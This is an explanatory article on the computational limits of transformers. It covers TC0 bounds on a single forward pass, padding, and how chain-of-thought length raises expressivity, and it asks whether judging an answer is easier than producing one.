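# Transformer expressivity limits and the cost of checking a solution versus producing one

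## What does it mean for checking to be easier than solving?

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Solving it involves trying digits, following the consequences and often going back. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they take to solve, has studied this difference since the early 1970s. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, runs its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or word fragment it writes. This limits how much sequential computation it can do before the next word appears. A narrower question is whether checking a solution fits within that limit more easily than producing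 one.

### P, NP and the open question

Complexity theorists usually define the difference between solving and checking precisely by counting steps. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds the length of the input raised to some fixed power. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can verify in polynomial time. One NP problem is whether a partly filled Sudoku grid, of any size, has a valid completion. The completion itself is the proof. The grid size has to vary because the 9-by-9 version has only finitely many puzzles, so growth rates don't apply to it.

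Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proof to check the answer. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse also holds, so that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe it does not. Still, some problems were known to be in NP before anyone showed that they were also in P. Mathematicians knew by the mid-1970s how to verify a short proof that a number is prime, but MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that a fully reliable polynomial-time test that needs no such proof came only in 2002.

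P versus NP was still open at the start of December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, although AI systems had by then settled several related problems. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper as resolving that problem but not P versus NP. A month earlier, according to Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm for a central NP problem, though the algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time.

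### What happens in one forward pass

Polynomial time is a crude stand-in for "fast", since an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps is useless. Aaronson defends it because most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, and because polynomials are the smallest family of functions that includes the linear ones and lets programmers build one efficient algorithm out of others. Neither reason helps with a transformer, because of the way the network computes.

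*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) briefly describes how a transformer works. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and its position in the text. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions (in models that generate text, only from itself and earlier positions), and a second operation transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer processes all positions in parallel and passes its results to the next. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a prediction of the next token.

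One such run through all the layers is a forward pass. It produces a prediction at every position, but a model generating text uses only the last one to choose the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Researchers call the new tokens a chain of thought when they are intermediate steps that the model later reads back.

A transformer does more computation in a single pass when the input is longer. On a text of 10,000 tokens, one attention operation compares about 50 million pairs of positions, and that count grows with the square of the length. The total computation is therefore polynomial in the input length. But the number of layers is fixed, so a 100-layer network applies 100 layers to a ten-word question and to a whole book.

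The limiting resource is therefore serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Membership in NP guarantees a checker that takes polynomially many steps, but those steps may form one long chain, and a long enough chain will not fit into a fixed number of layers. Even a problem that an ordinary computer solves in a single pass over the input may be out of reach if each step depends on the last. For a single forward pass, the useful question is whether a constant-depth checker exists, meaning one whose serial depth does not grow with the length of the input.

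Sudoku has one. Nobody needs to finish checking the first row before starting on the second.

### Circuits and their classes

Theorists study serial depth with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the final gate outputs a yes-or-no answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use families of circuits, with one for each length n, and study how size and depth grow with n. They usually also require a simple procedure that generates the circuit for any n, because otherwise the wiring could encode answers that no computer can work out.

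For example, a circuit can check a Sudoku solution using one OR gate for each digit in each row, column and box, to detect whether the digit appears among the nine cells. These 27 × 9 = 243 OR gates all work at once, and a single AND gate combines their outputs. A few more gates read the digits and compare the grid with the printed clues. A larger grid needs more gates and more inputs per gate, but the depth does not change, provided that a gate may take any number of inputs. With two-input gates, combining 243 outputs takes eight levels, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of outputs.

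Limits on depth and gate type define the smallest classes in the table below, while limits on the memory or time of an ordinary sequential computer define the larger ones.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
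| NC1 | Logarithmic depth, polynomial size; gates with at most two inputs | Finding the final order of five cups after a list of n rearrangements |
| L | A sequential computer with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few pointers into the input | Following a trail of arrows from A to see whether it reaches B, when each point has at most one outgoing arrow |
| NL | The same memory, plus guessing; the answer is "yes" if some series of guesses succeeds | Deciding whether any route leads from A to B, when points may have several outgoing arrows |
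| P | Polynomial time | Computing the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Each class contains the ones above it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP

Most of the links have short explanations. A small, logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace a majority gate, so a fixed number of majority layers fits inside NC1. A computer with logarithmic memory can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit by walking through it and storing only the current path. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, so a polynomial-time computer can map them all and search for a successful series of guesses.

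Of the inclusions linking AC0 to P, only the first, AC0 in TC0, is known to be strict. Polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute majority, so in effect they cannot count. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC0 equals P as open. If the two were equal, constant-depth circuits could do everything that polynomial-time computers can, which hardly anyone expects. The methods that worked against AC0 do not carry over to TC0. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) attributes this to the "natural proofs" barrier of Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who showed that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, those methods cannot establish strong lower bounds against TC0.

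This gap in knowledge matters for language models because, under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, every problem a transformer can decide in one forward pass is in TC0. Claims that no single pass can solve some problem in P usually assume the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than one of the classes above it.

Complete problems turn such conjectures into statements about particular tasks. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it by a much simpler procedure. The translation has to be simple because one that could use polynomial time could solve any problem in P by itself, and nearly every problem in P would count as complete. The cup problem is complete for NC1, the single-arrow trail for L, route search for NL, and circuit evaluation for P. So if constant-depth majority circuits of polynomial size could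 track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. P-complete problems such as circuit evaluation are the ones theorists most expect to resist large parallel speed-ups. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP.

### Three tasks called checking

So far "checking" has meant looking over a finished Sudoku, which is an unusually easy case. The word can refer to at least three tasks, and whether checking is easier to do in a forward pass than solving depends on which task it refers to.

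Suppose someone reads a list of a thousand rearrangements of five cups and announces only the final order. This bare answer gives almost no help to a checker who has the original list. Deciding whether the announced order is right is complete for NC1, just like finding the order. Similarly, for any yes-or-no problem, judging whether an unsupported "yes" is correct is the same as deciding the problem.

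A witness is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer. For the claim that a route leads from A to B, the route itself is a witness. The checker confirms that it starts at A, ends at B and has an arrow from each point to the next, and it can test all the arrows at the same time. Deciding whether a route exists is NL-complete, but checking a listed route is in AC0.

A trace is another kind of witness, which records the successive states of the computation that produced the answer. For the cups, it would list the order after every rearrangement. Each entry must follow from the one before by a single rearrangement, so a checker can make a thousand small, independent comparisons instead of working through a chain of a thousand steps. A trace can also support a "no", for example by recording a full search that found no route, whereas a route or a filled grid can support only a "yes".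 However, a long computation produces a long trace.

One forward pass can check a trace if the trace is laid out so that each step is easy to find and compare. It can also check many other witnesses. When the pass is given only an answer, however, checking it is often no easier than solving the problem.

These distinctions are hard to see in Sudoku because the answer and the witness are the same object, a completed grid that can be checked directly. But an object can be a witness for one claim and a bare answer for another. Eurasia Review describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. The route is a complete witness that a round trip of that length exists, since anyone with the data can confirm that it visits every place once and add up the distances. The addition calls for majority gates, so this check belongs in TC0. The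 route alone doesn't show that no shorter trip exists, so for that claim it was a bare answer. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units and proved Helsgaun's route optimal only on 20 May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on one processor.

### Depth, arithmetic and tokens

"Easier" also needs a careful definition, because a computation can become easier by one measure and not by another. Two such measures are serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another, and total arithmetic, the number of operations regardless of their order. Adding 1,024 numbers always takes 1,023 additions. Adding them one at a time takes 1,023 serial steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes only ten, because the additions in each round can happen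 at the same time. Pairing therefore cuts the depth by a factor of about a hundred without changing the total arithmetic.

The number of tokens written is a third measure of a language model's work. Each new token takes another forward pass, which cannot start until the previous token exists. Writing more tokens therefore lets a model do more sequential computation than its layers allow in a single pass. A 100-layer model that writes a 10,000-token chain of thought can perform up to a million layer computations in sequence. A checker of the same size that reads the finished chain in one pass performs 100 in sequence and writes a single token, its verdict.

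Checking reduces arithmetic much less than it reduces sequential steps, and perhaps not at all. Each token passes through every layer once, whether the model is reading or writing it, as long as the writing model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, as deployed systems do. A checker that reads 10,000 tokens therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as the generator that wrote them, but does far more of it in parallel. Adding blank padding tokens to the input also increases the arithmetic a pass can do in parallel, without increasing the number of layers.

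## What can a transformer compute in one pass, and what do written steps add?

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved the limit mentioned in the previous section, that a single forward pass can decide only problems in TC0. The proof shows how to construct, for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that produce the same output. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k (or at most k) of its inputs are 1, for some chosen k. Using majority gates instead also gives TC0.

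The proof assumes log precision, which means the number of bits in each value inside the network grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 1,000,000 doubles the number of bits. A value can then hold the address of any position in the text, but one vector can't store the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assumed infinitely precise numbers, which can store an unlimited amount of memory in a single value.

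### Why one pass fits in TC0

Almost every operation in a transformer layer takes only a few numbers as input. Under log precision, those numbers contain c log n bits in total, for some constant c. A circuit can compute any function of so few bits, including exponentials, divisions and whole feedforward networks, by looking up the output in a table. The table has one row for each possible input, which makes 2^(c log n) = n^c rows. For example, when n is 1,024 and c is 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has n² = 1,048,576 rows. The circuit has one AND gate to recognize each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of output. With a layer of NOT gates, its depth is 3.

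Attention also needs an operation that is not small, because it adds up contributions from all n positions. A circuit can do this by counting how many of the numbers have a 1 in each binary place, then combining the counts. The counting is where threshold gates come in. A circuit can therefore reproduce one layer in five stages:

1. For every pair of positions at once, look up the similarity score of their two vectors (depth 3).
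2. For each position, add up its n scores (depth s, where s is the depth of the adding circuit).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply the result by the other position's vector (depth 3).
4. Add up the n weighted vectors (depth s).
5. Look up the output of the feedforward network (depth 3).

Encoding the input takes another 3 levels, so a transformer of d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, or 903 + 200s for 100 layers. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so a longer text makes the circuit bigger but no deeper.

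A simple procedure can also generate these circuits, as required. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any n. The machine only has to keep a few counters, such as the current layer, position and table row.

The argument never uses the values of the weights, so further training cannot take a model past the bound. It also uses little that is special to transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel would meet similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff: the property that makes transformers cheap to train on a huge scale also keeps their computations shallow. (All of this concerns growth with input length, and rules out nothing for a given model on short inputs.)

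One technical gap is that the proof treats each long sum as if the network added the numbers exactly and rounded once at the end. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the numbers can change the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the TC0 bound still holds with step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers. They left open the case of floating-point numbers with log precision.

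### Precision, attention and padding

If the number of bits per value stays constant while the input grows, a transformer eventually loses the ability to count. Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2 reads up to 4,096 tokens and uses a 16-bit format that has no value between 256 and 258. Li and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot give exactly equal attention to 257 tokens. They proved that constant-precision transformers can decide only problems in AC0, the class without majority gates.

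Their proof treats a running sum as a finite-state machine with one state for each number the format can represent. Rounded addition preserves order, so adding the same number to a larger total never gives a smaller result. Such a machine cannot cycle between states the way it would need to in order to track whether a count is odd or even. AC0 circuits can simulate any finite-state machine that never cycles in this way.

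Restricting attention has a similar effect. In unique hard attention, a simplified model that theorists often use, each attention head copies information from the single highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. These transformers stay inside AC0 even with much more precise numbers, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that they cannot solve some AC0 problems. If a head may average over all the positions that tie for the highest score, it can count again, and the bound returns to TC0.

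These results are upper bounds, so they don't establish that a transformer can solve everything in TC0. There is reason to doubt that it can, because one attention operation compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates, or n¹⁰. Padding the input with blank tokens provides the extra capacity. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives a direct construction. Each blank token represents one gate or wire of the circuit, and the position encodings describe how they connect. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit level, with the first copying values along the wires and the second combining them at the gates. With polynomially many blank tokens, constant-precision transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, and log-precision transformers exactly those in TC0.

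Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, used logic to show the same match with TC0. TC0 contains exactly the properties of a text that can be expressed by certain formulas about positions, which may include phrases such as "for most pairs of positions i and j". To evaluate a formula with k variables on a text of n tokens, the transformer uses n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. A formula about pairs therefore needs a million blanks on a text of 1,000 tokens. Each blank tests one pair, and an attention head then determines whether most pairs pass.

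The choice of model matters less once padding is available. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that the match holds for both averaging hard attention and the softmax attention of real models. Wider vectors and more than log precision do not change it, as long as each position has enough bits to store its own address. For a fixed number of layers, the class depends only on whether precision grows with the input (TC0) or not (AC0).

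Researchers have only partly settled whether an unpadded transformer falls short. London and Kanade proved that it does at constant precision, if the weights can differ freely between input lengths. They could not prove it at log precision, because that would require stronger lower bounds on threshold circuits than anyone has. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers of realistic size fall short at both precisions.

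### Multiplying permutations

The cup problem from the previous section is the standard example of a problem that seems too sequential for one pass. Mathematicians call it the word problem of S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The net effect of a list of n permutations is their product, and the yes-or-no version of the problem is to decide whether that product returns every object to its starting position.

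A logarithmic-depth circuit can multiply a list of permutations by multiplying neighboring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. For 1,024 permutations this takes ten rounds, the same number as adding 1,024 numbers in pairs. Majority gates can do the addition in constant depth, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and it is enough to count them. Nobody has found a way to replace the rounds with counting for permutations, because their order affects the result.

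David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is NC1-complete. His proof turns a logarithmic-depth circuit into a list of permutations, and the main difficulty is the AND gate. Suppose list A has the net effect of a five-cycle (a permutation that moves all five objects around one loop) when condition a holds, and no net effect when it fails. List B does the same for condition b with a different five-cycle. The combined list applies A, then B, then A in reverse, then B in reverse. If a fails, A and its reverse have no effect, so B and its reverse cancel. If b fails, A and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both conditions hold, the four parts don't cancel, because the order of permutations matters. For a suitable pair of five-cycles, the net effect is then also a five-cycle, so the combined list encodes "a and b".

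Negation adds at most one permutation, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most about four times longer, so log₂ n levels give at most about 4^(log₂ n) = n² permutations, which is polynomial in n.

The trick requires at least five objects. With four or fewer, repeating it a few times always cancels everything out, and TC0 circuits can compute the product. So a transformer with enough padding can in principle track four cups in one pass through a list of any length. It can track five only if TC0 = NC1.

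### Which limits are proved

Some limits on constant-precision transformers can be proved without relying on a conjecture. The classic example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that parity is not in AC0. One way to see why is to fix most of an AC0 circuit's input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which settles its output, and an OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1, which settles its output too. Gates with few inputs may survive, but they are simple enough to merge into the next level. Repeating this removes the levels one by one, until the output depends on only a few of the unfixed bits. Parity still depends on all of the unfixed bits, so the circuit cannot compute it.

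Therefore, no constant-precision transformer can compute parity in one pass on arbitrarily long inputs. Threshold gates can count, so parity is in TC0, and this argument does not rule out computing it at log precision.

Limits above TC0 almost all depend on conjectures, and not all on the same one:

| Problem | One pass cannot solve it if |
|---|---|
| Product of n permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
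| Whether a route exists, with one-way arrows | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Evaluating a given circuit | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability of logical formulas | TC0 ≠ NP |

The conjectures get weaker from top to bottom, and so more likely to be true. If TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from every larger class, but the reverse does not follow. If TC0 = NC1, for example, one pass could track the cups but might still be unable to evaluate circuits.

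The one exception concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row without using a column twice. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that TC0 circuits cannot compute permanents if the circuits must satisfy the strictest of the usual rules about how simply they can be generated. Later work, including a proof by David Chiang, placed transformers inside that strict version of TC0. Together, these results show that no log-precision transformer with one fixed set of weights can compute permanents in a single pass. But computing permanents is at least as hard as any problem in NP, so this does not establish a limit for any problem in P.

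Progress on the conjectures has been slow. Krishnan and Mossel (2026) report in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* that the strongest depth-sensitive results for threshold circuits only reach the boundary between depth two and depth three. One of these results shows that a certain function needs roughly n^1.5 gates at depth two. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that some function in NC1 can't be computed with polynomially many gates at any constant depth. In mid-2026, Krishnan and Mossel still described superpolynomial lower bounds for general threshold circuits as a central open problem.

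Krishnan and Mossel proved a limit at every depth for networks built from ReLUs, the simple units common in feedforward layers. They found a function that such a network can compute with n + 1 layers of constant width, but that much shallower networks of polynomial width cannot. This limit applies only if the output must be exactly right to infinitely many digits. TC0 circuits can compute the function to polynomially many digits. They also showed that a similar result for yes-or-no outputs and numbers of limited precision would prove that an explicit problem is outside TC0.

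The AI-produced results of late 2026 described in the previous section do not affect these conjectures. VP ≠ VNP also concerns permanents, but it limits formulas built from additions and multiplications of ordinary numbers. Threshold circuits work on individual bits and may use methods that no such formula can express, so the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not show how large they must be. None of the limits in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them.

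### What written steps add

A transformer's power with a chain of thought depends on how the chain's length grows with input length. The table gives the main results for log-precision transformers.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the permutation product |
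| About n² | Also whether a route exists, with one-way arrows |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer with a chain of logarithmic length can solve only problems in L, the class solvable with logarithmic memory. They reported finding no concrete problem where so short a chain would help. Li and colleagues tightened the bound to TC0, or to AC0 at constant precision.

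The argument for the tighter bound uses a circuit that checks every possible chain instead of writing one. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 2^(log₂ n) = n possible chains of length log₂ n. The circuit can include a separate subcircuit for each chain, and these check in parallel whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. A larger vocabulary only raises the power of n. The method fails for longer chains, since checking every chain of n binary tokens would require 2^n subcircuits.

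With a number of written steps linear in the input length, a transformer can simulate a finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of its finitely many states it is in. The model writes down the state after each symbol, and each new state depends only on the last one and the next symbol. For the cups, the state is their current order. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer with linearly many steps is therefore strictly more powerful than one limited to a single pass. At constant precision, this holds without any conjecture, because the model can compute parity, which a single pass cannot, by writing the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on.

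Linear chains have limits as well. A model that writes t tokens after reading n does work proportional to at most (n + t)², up to logarithmic factors, since each token attends to all the earlier ones. For a linear chain, where t is proportional to n, this is roughly quadratic in n. If linear chains could handle every context-free language, a family that includes nested brackets and most programming-language syntax, they would provide a roughly quadratic-time parsing method, which nobody has found.

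The same calculation proves half of the claim in the last row. If t is polynomial in n, then so is (n + t)², and an ordinary computer can simulate the whole process in polynomial time. The model therefore can't decide any problem outside P. Proving the other half requires showing that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation by writing out its steps.

### Simulating a Turing machine

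A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head over one cell at a time. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol to write there, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The difficulty is that the tape can be arbitrarily long while the transformer's vectors are short, so the model never stores the tape. Instead, it works out the one symbol it needs from the record of earlier steps:

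1. An attention head adds up all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. The total is the current position of the head on the tape.
2. Another attention head finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that same position.
3. The model reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the machine has never visited the cell, the cell still has its original contents.
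4. A feedforward network looks up the rule for the current state and symbol, and the model writes the result as the next token.

The second step is tricky because attention computes averages, not sums, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after 10 steps and as 3/12 after 12. The transformer has to match these values even though they differ. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the transformer's normalization operation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. Normalizing the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) removes the step count i and leaves a vector that depends only on the position x. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 when the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

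The margin can be very small. For positions 3 and 4 the dot product is about 0.997, and for positions 100 and 101 it is about five billionths less than 1. This is one reason the construction uses an idealized form of attention that gives all its weight to the highest score. It also requires a slightly generalized form of normalization and heads that attend only to earlier positions.

Since each token carries out one step, t tokens can simulate t steps of the machine, and a polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve any problem in P. Li and colleagues found a simpler construction for circuits, in which each token is the output of one gate. To write a token, the model fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, which are either in the original input or already in the chain, and applies AND, OR or NOT. A circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is. London and Kanade note that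 the transformer needs only two layers.

Blank tokens cannot replace written steps. Within a pass, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and stops at the last layer. A written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. A blank token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back. The model can therefore process all the blanks at once, and a padded pass stays within TC0. If polynomially many blanks could replace polynomially many written steps, TC0 would equal P.

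A compromise is to repeat a block of layers more times as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about log n repetitions, together with padding, are enough to decide whether a route exists. For a million tokens that means about 20 repetitions, while a written chain could be far longer than the input. If the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of log n, the model can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that complexity theorists regard as efficiently solvable in parallel. Most theorists believe that P-complete problems lie outside NC, and those problems would still require a chain of thought.

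### How many steps some problems need

The constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough, but a shorter one might also work. Running time on an ordinary machine is a poor guide to the minimum chain length. For example, a Turing machine needs about n steps to check that n bits are all 1, because it has to read each one. A transformer can do it in one pass with a single attention head that searches for a 0.

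*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers with unique hard attention, without assuming any conjecture. Its main theorem says that if a problem can be solved with a chain whose length grows more slowly than the input, then there is a way to fix a small share of the input symbols, say 10%, that settles the answer whatever the rest are. The fixed symbols draw the attention heads away from the others.

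This is not an obstacle for the all-ones question, since a single 0 settles the answer. The answer to parity stays open until the last bit is known, so parity needs a chain of linear length, and writing the running parity after each bit is optimal up to a constant factor. Multiplying two numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a route exists also need chains of at least linear length, and Amiri and colleagues found chains that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

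If a finite-state machine's problem is in AC0, a transformer with this type of attention can solve it without a chain. Otherwise, it needs a chain of linear length. The permutation product is not in AC0, so the five-cup problem provably requires a long written record, and the proof doesn't assume TC0 ≠ NC1.

These bounds depend heavily on the restriction to unique hard attention, however. Attention that averages can count, so in principle it can compute parity without a chain. Real transformers use averaging attention, yet they consistently have trouble learning parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues cite earlier work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, who attributed this to parity's sensitivity, since changing any single bit changes the answer. Weights that compute such a function have to be set very precisely, and ordinary training rarely finds them. The hard-attention bounds may therefore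 be a better description of what transformers learn than of what they could compute with ideal weights.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the chain contained every running parity, or only every second or third one, but failed with sparser chains. Replacing the chain with dots helped much less, even with more dots than input bits. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote chains whose length grew at least linearly with the input.

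### Early experiments with small transformers

In the best-known early test of the theory, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was addition modulo 7 (and modulo 2, which is parity), where counting is enough and a shallow network should succeed. The other three appear to be inherently sequential: composing permutations of five objects, evaluating a random circuit, and iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. Cryptographers use iterated squaring in puzzles meant to take a fixed amount of time regardless of how many processors are available.

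Li and colleagues compared three kinds of training on models that differed in depth but all had 8 attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. Each model trained for up to a million steps, on 64 new examples per step. In the first kind of training, the model learned only from the final answer, and in the second, it wrote a chain of intermediate results before answering. The third, which they called "hint", is the most informative comparison. The model received the same intermediate results as training targets but could not read them back. If a chain helped only by giving the model more to learn from, the hint should have helped just as much.

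On the three sequential tasks, the chain always gave better results than the hint, which was at least as good as the answer alone. The chain's advantage was largest for shallow networks. On permutations, models without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects, while models with a chain solved the task well. For iterated squaring, a single layer was enough with a chain. On addition modulo 7, shallow networks did well with only the hint at moderate lengths, as the theory predicts, and the chain mainly helped on longer inputs.

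As a shortcut for scoring chains, the researchers gave each model the correct chain and measured how often it predicted every token, rather than having it write its own. They considered this a stricter test than scoring the final answer, since a model can sometimes reach the right answer through a faulty chain.

A year later London and Kanade ran a similar test of padding on parity with a two-layer network. When each position could attend only to earlier ones and there were no blank tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When every position could attend to the whole input, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and models with one blank token per input bit did better still. But all of these models needed intermediate targets during training. When trained only on the final answer, none beat chance at any length, although parity is in TC0.

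## Is judging a bare answer easier than computing it?

For a yes-or-no question, judging a bare answer is the same task as computing it, so the limits in the previous section's table apply to both.

Answers with more than one bit might seem to leave room for a difference. They do eventually, but only once they get fairly long.

### Trying every short answer at once

If a constant-depth circuit can judge whether a proposed answer to a four-option multiple-choice question is right, another constant-depth circuit can produce the answer. The second circuit runs four copies of the first in parallel, each on the question and a different option. A few extra gates then output the first accepted option, in order from A to D. These gates add three levels, one each of NOT, AND and OR, so a checker of depth 50 becomes a producer of depth 53, however long the question is.

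The same method works for any answer of at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. As with the short chains of thought in the previous section, there are only n^c possibilities, so the circuit can run a copy of the checker on each one and output the first candidate that passes. Polynomially many copies of a polynomial-size circuit still have polynomial size. So if TC0 contains a checker for such answers, it also contains a producer.

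When a problem has exactly one right answer, a checker can compute that answer itself and compare it with the one it was given. This takes little more computation than producing the answer, so the two tasks differ in depth by at most a few levels.

A single-token answer is short in this sense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries about 17 bits, and the vocabulary does not grow with the question, so the number of copies stays constant as the input gets longer. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are also short, since they are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. If no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can produce the answers to some family of questions with answers this short, then none can reliably judge a bare answer to them.

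### The cost in width

The copies add almost no depth, but they add a lot of width, meaning the amount of computation that happens side by side.

| Answer | Bits | Candidates to check |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 2 | 4 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 17 | 100,000 |
| Three positions in a list of 1,000 numbers | 28 | About 166 million |
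| True or false for each of 1,000 variables | 1,000 | About 10^301 |

TC0 permits any polynomial amount of width, so the extra width doesn't affect the theorem for short answers. But if judging one option takes up most of what a trained network can do in a pass, it can't judge four. Blank padding tokens could provide the space, but for a question of 1,000 tokens, a separate copy for each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary would take 100 million positions. Training would also have to find weights that use the space this way.

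The copies could share some work, such as processing the question, so these figures are upper bounds. Still, a model of fixed size may well be able to judge an answer in one pass even if it could not have produced that answer in one pass. This gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because it comes from limited width, and a wider model of the same depth could in principle close it.

Checking an answer can take much less arithmetic than finding it, as the 3SUM problem shows. The task is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Checking three proposed positions takes one short addition. A constant-depth circuit can find the numbers by testing every triple at once, but a list of 1,000 numbers has about 166 million triples, and one attention operation compares at most a million pairs. The standard sequential method sorts the list and needs roughly n² steps for n numbers, or about a million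 for this list.

Computer scientists long conjectured that no method could do much better than n². Aaronson recounts hearing in October 2026 that an Anthropic model had found a faster one. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists this conjecture among several about the best possible running times of basic problems, all of which were disproved within a few weeks that month. Proved limits are much weaker. Nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input. Stronger limits can be proved for circuits of constant depth. The paper shows that exhaustive search is hard to beat in such circuits for problems such as orthogonal vectors, which asks for two lists of bits that never have a 1 in the same place. The answer to that problem is again just a pair of positions, so its depth gap is zero and all the difficulty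 is in the width.

### When a long answer is its own witness

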